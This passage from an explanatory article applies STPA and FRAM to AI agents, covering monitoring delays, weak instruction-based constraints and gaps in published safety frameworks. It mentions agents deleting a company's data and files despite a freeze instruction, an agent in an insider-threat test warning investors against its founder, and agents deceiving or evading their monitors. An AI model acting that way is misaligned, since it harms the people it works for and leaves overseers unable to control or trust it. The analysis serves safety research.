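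One of these methods was used to search developers' published safety frameworks for commands that nobody is assigned to give. The frameworks describe access controls and monitoring in some detail, but they don't name who has the authority to pause or restrict a system, or who reports incidents. Someone has the authority to expand an agent's deployment, but the frameworks don't name anyone who can reduce it. Companies may have assigned these roles without saying so, but an outsider can't check.

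STPA turned up a stop command that comes too late, either because the warning is slow to arrive or because the company's procedure is slow to act on it. In symbols, stopping an agent helps only if

t(warning) + t(decision) + t(shutdown) < t(harm).

The published material gives a monitoring delay of 30 minutes, which is 200 times the nine seconds in which PocketOS lost its data. Better decisions would not make up for that delay, so fast and irreversible actions have to be checked before they happen. OpenAI's staff had a different problem on 27 June 2026, when the warning reached them in time and they decided not to stop the run. An analyst would classify that as the first type of unsafe control action, in which nobody gives a needed command.

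Carlucci and colleagues used a third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), to look for trouble that builds up while everyone does their job normally. They identified four patterns:

- Drift: staff add exceptions to permissions and remove alarms that never seem to catch anything. Each change is reasonable, but the changes weaken every safeguard in the same direction.
- A new model: the company upgrades the agent overnight and keeps monitors that it tuned for the old one.
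- Saturation: the agent writes more and more of the code and tests, which then become the standard for judging its later work.
- Anchoring: a reviewer reads the agent's explanation along with its code, and checks the code against the explanation.

Testing the model alone would find none of these, since they depend on how the people and software around it work. But nobody has confirmed that they occur. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents about a generic company, whereas FRAM is meant for people who can watch the work being done. The researchers also dropped two patterns that didn't hold up, one of which turned out to be an ordinary software-quality problem.

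### The four questions for a method from aviation

STPA comes from industries such as aviation, where people mostly agree on what counts as a disaster. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) points out that AI often lacks this consensus. People agree that a deleted database is a loss, but they can disagree about an agent's warning. In one of the insider-threat tests, an agent worked for a founder who had quietly paid himself from a failing company, and it sometimes warned the investors. The founder would list the warning as a loss, while the investors would probably list a failure to warn them. STPA exposes this disagreement at its first step but can't resolve it.

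Carlucci and colleagues note that FRAM also assumes people and systems are doing their best in imperfect conditions, so it doesn't fit an agent that deliberately evades its monitors. STPA is more flexible, because an analyst can list deception as a cause of false feedback. But the analyst can list only the causes they think of, and an agent that searches hard for a way to finish its task may find another.

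The constraints still work when something outside the agent enforces them, such as a database that rejects the delete command. An instruction to the agent, like Lemkin's freeze, is a much weaker constraint.

Finding good constraints takes time, and the results depend on who does the work. Carlucci and colleagues expect that different analysts with the same sources would produce different diagrams and hazards. Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison, STPA found everything older methods found and more, and cost much less. Their claim calls for some caution because they helped develop the method and cite presentations at its own workshops. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a small effort for Google, but someone whose agent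 is deleting files now can use such an analysis only if it already exists.

Language models can speed up the work. Carlucci and colleagues used one to suggest possible causes, but warned that this can skew which causes analysts consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to a tool of this kind. The hazards included someone steering the analysis by tampering with the system description, which is close to prompt injection, and the tool emailing a report while its own checks were still finding errors.

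An STPA diagram doesn't show what a particular model tends to do. Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5 behaved very differently in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated challenges, yet both would appear in the diagram as the same box with the same arrows. Analysts need to test the model to learn which unsafe commands to expect, and Carlucci and colleagues recommend using both STPA and model testing.

Someone also has to decide where to draw the diagram's boundary. Carlucci and colleagues draw it around the developer and list losses from the developer's point of view, such as stolen intellectual property. Leveson and Thomas allow for losses to anyone, including people outside the system, but the analyst still has to think of those people. Someone analysing OpenAI's hacking tests in June 2026 could have listed the package store, the model and the company's own secrets without seeing any particular reason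 to add Hugging Face.
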